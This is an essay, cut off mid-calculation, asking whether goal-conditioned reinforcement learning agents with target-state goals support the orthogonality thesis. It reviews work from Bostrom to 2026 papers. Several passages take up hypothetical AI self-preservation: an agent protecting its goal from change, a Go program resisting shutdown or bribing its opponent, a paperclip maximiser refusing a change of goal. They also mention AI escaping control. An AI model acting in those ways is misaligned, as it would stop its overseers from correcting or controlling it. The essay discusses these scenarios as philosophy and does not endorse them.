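# Whether target-state goals are rich enough to support the orthogonality thesis

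## The orthogonality thesis and agents that are told which state to reach

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use the thesis as a premise. If it is true, a machine will not come to value what people value merely by being intelligent, so its makers have to address its goals separately.

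Most arguments for the thesis are philosophical, but goal-conditioned agents in machine learning appear to offer more concrete support. Engineers train such an agent once, and it can then pursue different goals, given as inputs, without retraining. These agents seem to illustrate the thesis on a small scale, but their goals are usually states to reach, such as a position for a robot's gripper, whereas the thesis covers final goals of every kind. How much they support the thesis therefore depends on how many of those goals can be expressed as states to reach.

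### Bostrom's thesis and its narrower forms

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which each point represents a possible agent. He used "intelligence" fairly narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be highly intelligent in this sense and still want something pointless. Bostrom imagined a machine that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, another that calculates the digits of pi forever, and another that tries to bring about as many paperclips as possible. He also discussed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man may still plan perfectly well, which is all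 the thesis requires of him.

Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He added that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so engineers who know how to build a very intelligent machine might still find it hard to give it the goal they intended.

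Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, went further and called the thesis false if taken literally. He narrowed it to a version he could defend by excluding two groups of goals. The first group is goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult each time it checks what it wants. The second is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. An agent with such a goal might start out at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay there, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. Armstrong also dropped the idea that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. His restricted thesis is only that highly intelligent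 agents can exist with more or less any final goal outside the two excluded groups. These modest exclusions don't rule out goals about timing, upkeep and other people, so the restricted thesis still covers them.

Armstrong argued partly that anyone who denies the thesis must name some goal and hold that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world. This implies that a society would fail to build one even with a million years, huge resources and every wish to succeed. He also noted that some designs have orthogonality built in. If an agent maximises a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and its programmer wrote that formula as a separate part, the programmer can replace the formula and the rest of the agent will plan and calculate as before. Armstrong wrote that the thesis would be trivially true for such agents, but he set them aside because neural networks,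 genetic algorithms and human beings do not have a separate utility function. Goal-conditioned agents fit this division awkwardly. They are neural networks, with abilities that training has spread over many numerical weights, but they also have an input that lets a user choose the goal.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry by the AI alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens offered people enormous wealth for every paperclip they made, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the weak form, since minds can solve this problem, there is some possible agent that solves it because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and that wanting paperclips for their own sake adds no difficulty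 beyond that of making them. Impossible goals, such as Yudkowsky's example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, are not counterexamples to the thesis.

Yudkowsky also made clear that the thesis does not require every design to accept every goal, only that at least one possible agent exists for each goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a reward-seeking agent, can care only about functions of its own sensory data, and he did not count this against the thesis. Similarly, if goal-conditioned agents can accept only target states, they are weaker evidence for the thesis but do not count against it, since some other design may accept the goals they cannot.

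### A robot on a floor of 25 cells

A toy case helps explain the field's vocabulary. A robot stands on a five-by-five grid of square cells. Cell (3,4) is in the third column from the west and the fourth row from the south. The robot starts in (1,1), and a lamp with a switch stands in the far corner, (5,5).

A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. On this floor it consists of the robot's cell and whether the lamp is on, so there are 50 states. An *observation* is the data from the robot's sensors, which may leave out much of the state. With a camera that shows only the neighbouring cells, a robot in (1,1) cannot tell whether the lamp is on. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step. It can move one cell north, south, east or west, or press the switch, which works only in the lamp's cell. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state.

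A *reward function* gives each step a number. The robot's designer might write one that gives 1 for arriving in cell (3,4), at which point the attempt ends, and 0 for everything else. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that goal-conditioned agents come from, a program improves its policy by trial and error so that it collects as much reward as it can expect to. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward after one step and so on, the program tries to maximise the *return*,

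r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Let γ be 0.9. The shortest route from (1,1) to (3,4) takes five moves and earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A detour of seven moves earns 0.9⁷, about 0.48. So the robot has a reason to take the short route even though the reward function does not mention speed.

"Be in cell (3,4)" is a *target-state goal*, meaning that the robot achieves it as soon as it is in a specified state or any one of several specified states. Two of the 50 states satisfy this goal, one with the lamp on and one with it off.

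### One policy that takes the goal as an input

With an ordinary policy, a designer who wants the robot in (2,5) instead has to change the reward function and retrain. A goal-conditioned policy avoids this because it takes both the state and the goal as input. Its *goal space* is the set of goals it can accept.

Leslie Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented an early method for goals that change while the agent is at work. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. Each entry is an estimate of how many steps the agent will need to reach the goal if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number is zero if the agent is already at the goal. Otherwise it is one, for the present step, plus the smallest number the agent can expect from the next state. The agent takes the action with the lowest entry for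 its current state and goal.

When the robot moves north from (1,1), it learns something relevant to every destination, including those it was not heading for. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains that her program used this to update its estimates for all goals after each step. It then learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that the standard method, Q-learning, needed. In the same paper, she described "goals of achievement" as a restriction of the general problem, in which a designer may attach any rewards to any states. This restriction, which matters for the orthogonality thesis, was thus a deliberate choice at the start, and it made learning more efficient.

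The table for the floor with 50 states and five actions needs 50 × 5 × 50 = 12,500 entries, and this number grows with the square of the number of states, so tables soon become too large. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan et al., 2015) replaces the separate value functions for each goal with a single neural network. The network takes a state and a goal and estimates the discounted reward the agent can expect when pursuing that goal from that state. Because similar goals call for similar estimates, the network can give reasonable estimates for goals it wasn't trained on. In one experiment, the network was trained only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could then guide an agent to goals in the fourth. This worked because the training included starting points in the fourth room, and the network used the same features to describe a cell as a starting point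 and as a goal.

That result bears on the thesis more directly than a long list of trained goals would, because the agent could competently pursue goals it had not been trained on, although every goal was still a place in a maze. Schaul and colleagues wrote that a goal could in principle be a state, a set of states or an arbitrary reward function, but most of their experiments used the simple case in which goals are states.

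### Learning from a miss

Early in training, an agent that is told which state to reach moves more or less at random and seldom reaches that state. If it is rewarded only for getting there, it has almost nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way around this problem that has since become standard. In the paper, each goal has a function that returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for states that don't, and the agent's task is to reach any state that satisfies it. The reward is −1 for every step that leaves the goal unsatisfied, and 0 otherwise.

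Suppose the robot on the 25 cells is told to reach (3,4) and has five moves. It goes north three times, then east to (2,4), which is next to the target, but then goes north again and ends in (2,5). Hindsight relabeling keeps the record of this attempt and adds a copy in which the goal is (2,5).

| Move | Cell reached | Reward if the goal is (3,4) | Reward if the goal is (2,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | (1,2) | −1 | −1 |
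| north | (1,3) | −1 | −1 |
| north | (1,4) | −1 | −1 |
| east | (2,4) | −1 | −1 |
| north | (2,5) | −1 | 0 |

In the original record, every move looks equally bad. The relabeled copy records a successful trip to (2,5), so it contains information about how to get there. The copy is still accurate because the goal affects what the robot chooses to do, not how the floor responds. The method needs a learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for another purpose, and a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. The second requirement is trivial to meet in the floor example, where the goal is the robot's current cell and the lamp can be ignored.

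Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the idea on strings of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so random flips will almost never produce the right one. A standard deep-learning agent solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits, and for up to 50 bits with relabeling. The team also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a chosen spot, slide a puck to a place beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The policies then worked on a physical arm without further training.

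The trick probably helps explain why target states have remained so common. Relabeling takes little computation when the final state alone determines which goal the agent has achieved, so a designer who wants its benefits has good reason to choose such goals.

### Goal-conditioned agents in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Zhu and Zhang's survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the typical goal space is part of the state space, with a binary reward for reaching the goal. Users may specify the goal as a list of numbers, an image or a sentence. The survey also includes less common goals, such as a running speed for a simulated cheetah or a total amount of reward to collect. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) similarly describes a goal as usually one of the states, though it may also be a phrase in ordinary language.

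Agents can now reach more difficult states. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated bodies to reach commanded goals without demonstrations or a reward function designed for the task. They varied the depth of the neural network, which in earlier work was usually two to five layers. A humanoid figure with a four-layer network fell over or threw itself toward the target. With 16 layers, it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, a figure with 64 layers collapsed on the ground, and one with 256 layers vaulted the wall. Compared with four layers, deeper networks did two to five times better on tasks with a robot arm and more than 50 times better on tasks with the humanoid.

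In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) studied how best to describe the target to the agent. They stated the field's aim as a policy that can reach any target state from any starting state in the least time. They proposed describing a state by its distance, in steps, from every other state, so that (3,4) becomes "five steps from (1,1), one step from (2,4)" and so on. These distances can be calculated from the discounted returns. On the 25-cell floor, the best return from (1,1) was 0.9⁵, and the exponent is the number of steps. An approximate version of this description improved results across 20 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, including some in which the agent had only camera pixels to go on.

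Physical robots can now take pictures as goals. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on recordings of robots and of people using their hands, then gave it images showing how the objects should end up. The same policy followed different images with no change to its weights. After further training on robot tasks, policies of this kind could also follow images shot from a human point of view. But the model usually failed on 20 real-world tasks that it attempted without task-specific training. Its average success rate was 20.0% when it had learned from robot data alone and 30.5% after Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human recordings.

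Among these recent systems, an agent for Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, has the widest range of goals. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, pointed out that goals in most existing tests are "typically target states or observations". Such goals would make no sense in Craftax, which generates a new world for every game, so the agent never sees the same view twice. They wrote 512 conditions instead, including collecting one piece of wood, growing a plant, crafting a diamond pickaxe and reaching the fifth level of the dungeon. Many different states satisfy each condition, and some conditions exclude each other, such as holding exactly four pieces of wood and holding exactly five.

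Their training method returns to Kaelbling's idea of updating every goal after every step. A walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist is also a successful walk to the dentist and an unsuccessful walk to the office, so a learner can use it to learn about all three goals. The network produces estimates for all 512 goals in one pass, which slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about a single goal. Relabeling each step 512 times would have been 264 times slower than that. The goals are much more varied than places in a maze, but a single observation is still enough to check each of them.

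### From one agent with many goals to any agent with any goal

The researchers who build these agents write about training methods, so the following argument from their work to the orthogonality thesis is a reconstruction.

1. A goal-conditioned agent keeps the same trained policy, and so the same abilities, when its goal changes.
2. While the agent pursues the goal that a user has handed it, that goal plays the part of a final goal.
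3. The agent pursues the different goals in its goal space with real competence.
4. Those goals are varied enough to stand for final goals in general. *(This is the premise in dispute.)*
5. What holds at this agent's level of ability also holds at other levels.
6. Therefore more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

The policy stays the same by construction. The next step can be defended against the objection that the robot has only one final goal, which is to do whatever its input specifies. An engineer could permanently fix the input at (3,4), which would produce a robot whose only goal is to reach (3,4). Doing the same for each of the 25 cells would give 25 robots with identical weights and different goals, as the thesis predicts.

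Most attempts in Craftax fail to reach the assigned goal, and Ma and colleagues' robot fails more often than it succeeds. These failures are weaker evidence against the orthogonality thesis than they might seem, because a diamond pickaxe is harder to get than a piece of wood for any player, and Yudkowsky's strong form already allows for goals that differ in difficulty. A goal that was easy to achieve but that capable agents could not pursue would be a problem for the thesis, but none appears in these experiments.

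Extrapolating to other levels of ability is a large step, though work by Wang and colleagues gives it a little support. They kept the type of goal the same and varied the depth of the network. A simulated humanoid that threw itself at its target when the network was shallow walked there when the network was deeper, so greater ability made the agent better at reaching the places it was sent to. But a simulated humanoid is far less intelligent than the agents Bostrom had in mind, and the argument needs other support to extend to them.

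Several of the philosophers' own examples of goals are hard to express as a yes-or-no test on a state. A machine that calculates the digits of pi forever never reaches a state in which it has finished. For a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, no number counts as success, since one more would always be better. The preferences of Parfit's man depend on the day of the week. Armstrong's exclusions don't rule out any of these goals, because all three are simple to describe and none refers to the agent's intelligence. If target states cannot express such goals, the argument supports only the much weaker conclusion that an agent with a given level of skill can have more or less any target state.

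People can take three views of the disputed premise. One is that target states are enough, because a state can contain so much, and a goal can pick out so many different sets of states, that agents that reach them on command are a fair test of the thesis. Another is that preferences for target states are a small part of all possible preferences, so success with them is little evidence about the rest. A third is that the restriction to target states excludes nothing, because one can rewrite any preference as a target state by adding more to the state's description, such as a record of everything that has happened so far.

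## The case that target states are enough

Yudkowsky noted that the orthogonality thesis requires only that at least one possible agent exists for each goal. If target states are a fair test of the thesis, a goal-conditioned agent supports it by providing an example, at its own level of skill, for every goal it can competently pursue.

The targets can also be completely pointless. A user can send the robot on the 25-cell floor to (2,5) for no reason, and it will plan the trip as carefully as if the cell held a fire extinguisher. This bears on the thesis because people who doubt it tend to doubt that a very capable agent would devote itself to something worthless, such as counting sand.

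Armstrong described two ways the thesis might fail for the superintelligent machines that people could build. Under what he called convergence, every such machine would have one of a few goals. Under incompleteness, their goals could vary a good deal, but none of them could have goals from certain large categories. Agents that reach target states are good evidence against convergence at their own level of skill, since a single network can pursue hundreds of unrelated targets. They are weaker evidence against incompleteness, because goals that are not target states might be one of the missing categories. Armstrong thought his own arguments also worked less well against incompleteness.

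Goal-conditioned agents use the same weights for every goal, so they keep their skills when the goal changes, which a collection of separately trained robots would not show. They are a modest working case of an idea from Armstrong, who argued that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions and choose the best one. Someone who denies the thesis has to hold that only machines with certain goals can have this skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed. Armstrong imagined an oracle, a machine that answers questions about the world accurately, working for a less intelligent AI with some goal G. The AI asks what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that best serves G, so together they form a superintelligent system with goal G.

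### How many goals a few facts allow

Single states provide only a narrow range of goals, but a target-state goal can also be a *goal set*, a set of states that all count as success. For example, a room described by three yes-or-no facts (whether the lamp is on, whether the door is open and whether a box is on the shelf) has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states.

| Way of writing the goal | Example | Number of goals |
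|---|---|---|
| One complete state | lamp on, door open, box off the shelf | 8 |
| A partial description | lamp on, door open | 26 |
| Any non-empty set of states | lamp on or door open, but not both | 255 |

In a partial description, the user can require each of the three facts to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, or 26 without the one that ignores every fact, and these include the 8 complete states. For a goal set, the user decides separately whether each of the 8 states counts as success. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible goal sets, including the empty set, which no state can satisfy. No partial description picks out exactly the four states in the table's last example.

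Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states, 59,048 partial descriptions and more than 10³⁰⁸ goal sets. Even the robot's floor, with only 50 states, has about 1.1 quadrillion goal sets. Many goals that do not sound like places to reach are goal sets, including "have at least a million paperclips" and "have exactly one lamp on in the building". But a goal set only divides states into successes and failures, so it cannot express a preference for one success over another.

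Goal sets can also make learning easier. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, studied planning problems in which a goal is a list of facts, such as "block A is on block B, and B is on C". Any state that contains those facts is a success, wherever the other blocks are. They tried three kinds of hindsight relabeling. The first used the complete final state as the new goal. The second used the largest part of the original goal that the agent had achieved. The third accepted the same structure built from different blocks, so an agent that was supposed to stack A, B and C but stacked D, E and F could learn from having built a tower of three. Relabeling with partial goals or matching structures produced policies that worked across large problems, because the agent could begin with easy goals and move to harder ones.

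### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

If an agent needed new training for each goal set, the huge number of sets would be of little use. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) showed how an agent can work out what to do for a new combination of goals from tasks it has already learned. The proof assumes that the environment involves no chance, that each attempt finishes in one of a fixed collection of end states, and that tasks differ only in the rewards for those end states. For yes-or-no goals, each end state earns either a high reward or a low one. The task "A and B" gives each end state the lower of its rewards under A and B, "A or B" gives it the higher, and "not A" swaps high and low.

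An experiment tested this in a four-room building, where the end states were the centres of the rooms. The agent trained on two tasks, finishing in either top room and finishing in either left room.

| Where the agent finishes | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left | Not top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Top right | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Bottom left | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
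| Bottom right | no | no | no | no | yes |

Ordinary value estimates are not enough for this, because they only reflect the successful end state that is easiest to reach. In the top-right room, an agent that has learned the "top" task has an estimate showing that it is close to success, but this does not help it reach the top-left room, which "top and left" requires. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore had the agent learn a separate estimate for each end state, with a large penalty for finishing in any other. The agent can combine these estimates by the same rules as the rewards, then head for the end state with the highest combined estimate. After training on two tasks, it could handle all 16 combinations without further learning. The method also worked in a video game that the agent saw as pixels. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue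 squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

The 16 combinations correspond to the 16 possible subsets of four end states, including the empty set. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) proved in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that this holds for any number of end states. An agent therefore needs only two collections of estimates, one for finishing in each end state when the user wants it and one for finishing there when the user doesn't. For a new goal set, the agent uses the "wanted" estimates for the states in the set and the "unwanted" estimates for the rest. Sixteen end states give 65,535 non-empty goal sets. In tests on samples of such goals, training on additional tasks did not improve final performance.

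Here, "not" restricts only where the agent finishes. An agent given the goal "not top" must finish outside the top rooms, but it can pass through them on the way. In the four-room experiment, an attempt finished only when the agent chose to stay at the centre of a room, so it could walk across a forbidden centre without failing. Never finishing counts as worse than any bad ending. This makes "not X" another kind of destination, which is different from a goal of never letting X happen.

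Chance causes a separate problem. Suppose an agent must choose between three doors. The red door leads to A 60% of the time, the blue door leads to B 60% of the time, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. The green door always leads to A or B, with equal probability. Red is best for reaching A and blue is best for reaching B, but green is best for "A or B" because it never fails. An agent that has only separate estimates for A and B would rate green at 50% for each, so it would choose red or blue. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that in some environments with chance, every non-empty goal set has a different best action. In their experiments, combined policies stayed close to the best results when the agent's moves rarely went wrong, and fell further behind as errors became more common.

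This result matters more for engineering than for the orthogonality thesis, because each goal set still has a best policy, so an agent that pursues it well could exist. But engineers cannot always obtain that policy by combining a few learned skills, which makes it less likely that one modestly sized set of weights can serve every goal set.

### Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, applied goal sets to robots that learn from a fixed store of recordings. Hindsight relabeling in this setting often uses a complete recorded state as the goal. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm moves a cube, and a state consists of 28 numbers, including the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and the position and rotation of the cube. An arm that only needs to put the cube in the right place must then also match the joint speeds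 from the recording.

Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling adds a *query mask*, a list with a one or a zero for each number in the state. The agent succeeds if the numbers marked with a one are close enough to those in a reference state, and it can ignore the rest. During training, the program pairs each relabeled goal with a random mask. Most masks select a few runs of neighbouring numbers, so nobody has to specify what the numbers mean.

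The method works because a state the agent has reached belongs to many goal sets, and the attempt is a successful example for all of them. Suppose the robot on the 25-cell floor ends in (2,5) with the lamp off. If the state has three entries, for column, row and lamp, seven masks select at least one entry. The attempt is therefore a successful example of reaching column 2, reaching row 5, ending with the lamp off, and each of the four combinations of these.

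Vélez García and colleagues tested the method with five learning algorithms. One imitated the recorded actions that led to a goal, and another learned to distinguish states that came later in a recording from random states. Two estimated the value of states or actions, and the fifth predicted how many steps remained. The researchers changed the goals and the test of success but kept each algorithm's learning objective.

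Across the five algorithms and five tasks in which an arm moved objects, average success rose from 24.5% with complete states to 55.0% with masks. Agents trained with an "oracle" choice of goal, in which the designers selected the relevant numbers before training, succeeded 60.6% of the time, but they would have needed retraining if different numbers became relevant. In mazes where the state contained nothing irrelevant, the three approaches scored 47.2%, 47.5% and 47.6%, so the gain on the arm tasks probably came from ignoring irrelevant numbers. In a maze for a simulated walking robot, however, masks reduced success from 82% to 54% with one of the value-based algorithms and from 61% to 30% with the other.

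The experiment most directly relevant to orthogonality used one trained network and seven tests of success. Only the mask and the reference state changed between tests.

| What had to match | Trained on complete states | Trained with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube's rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube's position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a cube in the air | 65% | 99% |
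| Position of the arm's tip | 78% | 98% |
| Position and rotation of the tip | 72% | 99% |
| Position and rotation of the tip, and gripper opening | 59% | 85% |

The network could switch between goals about the cube and goals about the arm without any change to its weights. It always matched the cube's position alone and matched the rotation more than half the time, but it had difficulty matching both together. Vélez García and colleagues suggested that the recordings might contain too few useful examples, or that learning many masks at once might cause interference. A network trained on complete states passed the same test 52% of the time, so a similar agent could achieve the goal, and the failure is not a counterexample to the thesis.

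Masks also can't express every goal set. In the room with three yes-or-no facts, they can express only the 26 partial descriptions, out of 255 possible sets. For example, no mask can express a goal that the arm could meet by putting the cube on either the left or the right. Boolean composition can express such goals, but it is guaranteed to produce the best behaviour only in deterministic environments.

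### Preferences that no notation can name

The view faces a mathematical objection when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the states are the possible numbers of paperclips, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any notation for goals uses finite strings of symbols, so all the goal sets it can name can be put in a list numbered from 0. One can then define a new set that contains 0 exactly when set 0 on the list does not, contains 1 exactly when set 1 does not, and so on. This set differs from every set on the list, so the notation cannot name it. Any notation can name only countably many goals (no more than there are whole numbers), but there are uncountably many possible preferences, so in this sense almost all of them have no name.

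The objection about preferences without a finite description applies equally to reward functions, computer programs and English sentences, so it is not a special problem for target states. Such a preference also could not fit in any finite memory, so no agent could have it as a goal, however intelligent. Armstrong's restricted thesis already excludes these preferences, because it covers only goals of feasible complexity. One could also limit the thesis to the claim that, for any goal some agent could have, a much more intelligent agent could have it too.

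This reply deals only with goals that nobody could write down. Target states could still be too narrow for the thesis because they leave out simple goals, such as having as many paperclips as possible.

### Supplied goals and final goals

A goal-conditioned agent may have a single final goal, which is to reach whatever state its input specifies. It would then be like a taxi driver who takes a passenger to the station but does not value being there for its own sake. If so, the experiments show one final goal combined with many instructions, and the variety of the instructions is little evidence about the variety of possible final goals.

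These agents' behavior supports the objection to some extent. When a user changes the robot's input from (3,4) to (2,5), the robot turns around and heads for the new cell. Armstrong noted that agents are less likely to achieve their goals if those goals change, which gives them a reason to prevent the change. A robot that wanted to be in (3,4) as an end in itself would therefore have a reason to stop people from changing its input. In the usual training, the goal stays fixed during each attempt and the robot's actions cannot affect it, so the robot has no opportunity to learn to protect it.

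The best reply builds on the point that an engineer could fix the input permanently. Armstrong argued similarly that instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else, can become final goals. Someone with a gun to their head may work hard at almost any task, although their final goal is only to avoid being shot. The gun changes what they work towards without changing their intelligence. Armstrong proposed putting both parties into one AI. One part is intelligent and cares about its own survival. A much simpler part checks progress towards some goal and punishes the intelligent part if it makes too little. The combined system pursues that goal even if the intelligent part, on its own, only wants to survive.

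By the same reasoning, the robot's network and a device that always supplies (3,4) together form a system with the goal of reaching (3,4), even if the network's own goal is to follow its input. The disagreement is then about whether the agent is the network or the whole system. Armstrong used an informal definition under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The whole system meets this definition because it ends up in (3,4) from any other cell on the floor.

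A critic could also ask for evidence that the agent would protect its goal or keep it after learning more about the world, which the experiments with goal-conditioned agents do not test. But the thesis concerns only which agents could exist, so a robot with a fixed goal input is a reasonable example of an agent with that goal. It is not evidence that a more capable agent would keep a goal it was given.

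### Agents that might reconsider their goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, questioned whether a truly intelligent agent would keep a pointless goal. They examined an argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that such AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They accepted both premises but thought each used "intelligence" in a different sense. The orthogonality thesis is true of *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. The claim about losing control requires *general intelligence*, which resembles human intelligence and includes the ability to step back from a task and consider whether it is worth doing.

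Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Writers who warn about AI expect such a program to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that it could win by bribing its opponent, but not to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon found this limit arbitrary. The program must already look beyond the board to think of bribery, so they saw no reason for it to stop short of questioning the value of winning. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could think about that goal and give it up.

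Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that an agent needs a standard for judging a possible change of goal, and that its present goal is the only standard it has. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It will judge the change by whether it leads to more paperclips, so it will usually keep its present goal. It would agree to change, for example, if a more powerful AI offered to make and maintain a mountain of paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise. On this account, the Go program can understand the idea that killing everyone would be bad, but it will reject the idea if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins" and killing everyone would not reduce its wins.

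Häggström admitted that his reply was somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is part of the dispute. He also said the reply would fail only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and knowing it compelled the agent to act on it. He doubted that all three conditions hold but did not rule it out.

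None of these philosophers discusses goal-conditioned agents in these papers, but their debate limits what we can conclude from such agents. The robot on the floor cannot evaluate whether (3,4) is worth reaching, so its behaviour is evidence only about instrumental intelligence. That is close to what Bostrom meant by "intelligence" when he stated the thesis, and Müller and Cannon accept the thesis on that reading. The rest of the dispute is about agents that can question their goals. Giving the robot a richer goal, such as maximising paperclips, would provide no more evidence about those agents if the robot still could not question its goal.

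## The case that target states are a small part of possible preferences

Most preferences involve more than dividing states into successes and failures. A person can prefer one success to another or one failure to another, trade a little of one thing for more of something else, and accept or refuse a risk. On the second view of the disputed premise, agents that capably pursue success-or-failure goals are therefore weak evidence about final goals in general.

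### Preferences with more than two grades

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) discusses a textbook exercise in which a robot crosses a small grid that contains a goal cell and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal, walking into the fire is no worse than staying at the start forever, because both are failures, but whoever set the task would almost certainly prefer that the robot stay at the start.

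Counting gives a rough idea of how many rankings are left out when outcomes can have only two grades. There are 13 ways to rank three outcomes from best to worst if ties are allowed. Goal sets can express seven of these, the one in which all the outcomes tie and the six with two grades. The room with a lamp, a door and a box has eight states, which allow 545,835 rankings. Goal sets can express 255 of them, or about one in 2,100, and the share shrinks as the number of states grows. Most of the rankings that goal sets can't express are arbitrary and nobody would care about them, but the same is true of most of the goal sets counted in favor of the first view.

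Discounting adds one distinction by making the robot on the 25-cell floor prefer quick successes to slow ones. But the robot cannot weigh speed against anything else. For example, its goal cannot express an owner's preference for having it in (3,4), and also having the lamp on if that takes no more than four extra steps.

| Starting cell (lamp off) | Steps straight to (3,4) | Steps by way of the lamp | Extra steps | What the owner prefers |
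|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 5 | 12 | 7 | go straight there |
| (5,4) | 2 | 5 | 3 | turn the lamp on first |

The goal "in (3,4)" sends the robot straight there from both cells, and "in (3,4) with the lamp on" sends it to the lamp from both. No other goal set works either. To get the right trip from (1,1), the owner must count being in (3,4) with the lamp off as a success. But then the robot will also go straight to that state from (5,4), because it is only two steps away. A reward function can handle the case without discounting by subtracting 1 point per step and adding 4.5 points if the robot arrives with the lamp on.

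### As many paperclips as possible

A user who can only specify target states has to approximate the goal of having as many paperclips as possible, and the obvious approximations fail in different ways.

A target state can be a threshold, such as "at least a million paperclips". By this standard, a machine that makes only 900,000 does no better than one that makes none, and a machine that has made a million has no reason to continue. If the world contains enough wire for exactly ten million paperclips and nothing depends on chance, a target of ten million produces the right behaviour, but the user has to know that number. If the user asks for eleven million, every plan fails equally and the machine has no basis for choosing between them.

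The user could instead attach a simple device that always sets the machine's goal to one more paperclip than there are now. The combined system would go on making paperclips forever, but it would plan only for the next one. Suppose the machine can bend one paperclip a minute by hand, or spend an hour building a press that makes 100 a minute. Bending by hand is always the quickest way to get the next paperclip, so the machine never builds the press. After a day it has 1,440 paperclips, while a machine whose goal was to make as many as possible would have built the press first and made 138,000.

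### An action that no goal set recommends

In a world without chance, a user who knows what the agent can achieve from its starting point can name the best achievable outcome as the target. This isn't enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a paperclip factory can end the year with no paperclips (outcome A), half a million (B) or a million (C), and its manager can choose among three actions.

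| | A: none | B: half a million | C: a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the manager's goal is a goal set, the best action is the one most likely to produce an outcome in that set. With three outcomes there are only seven non-empty goal sets, so it is easy to check them all.

| Outcomes that count as success | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best |
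|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | action 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | action 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | action 1 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | action 2 |
| A or C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | action 1 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | action 2 |
| A, B or C | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |

Action 3 is never the only best choice. It ties with the others when every outcome counts as success or when none does, but a manager with either goal has no reason to prefer it.

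Now suppose the manager wants as many paperclips as possible, so that A is worth 0, B is worth 0.5 and C is worth 1. The expected value of each action is the sum of its probabilities multiplied by these values:

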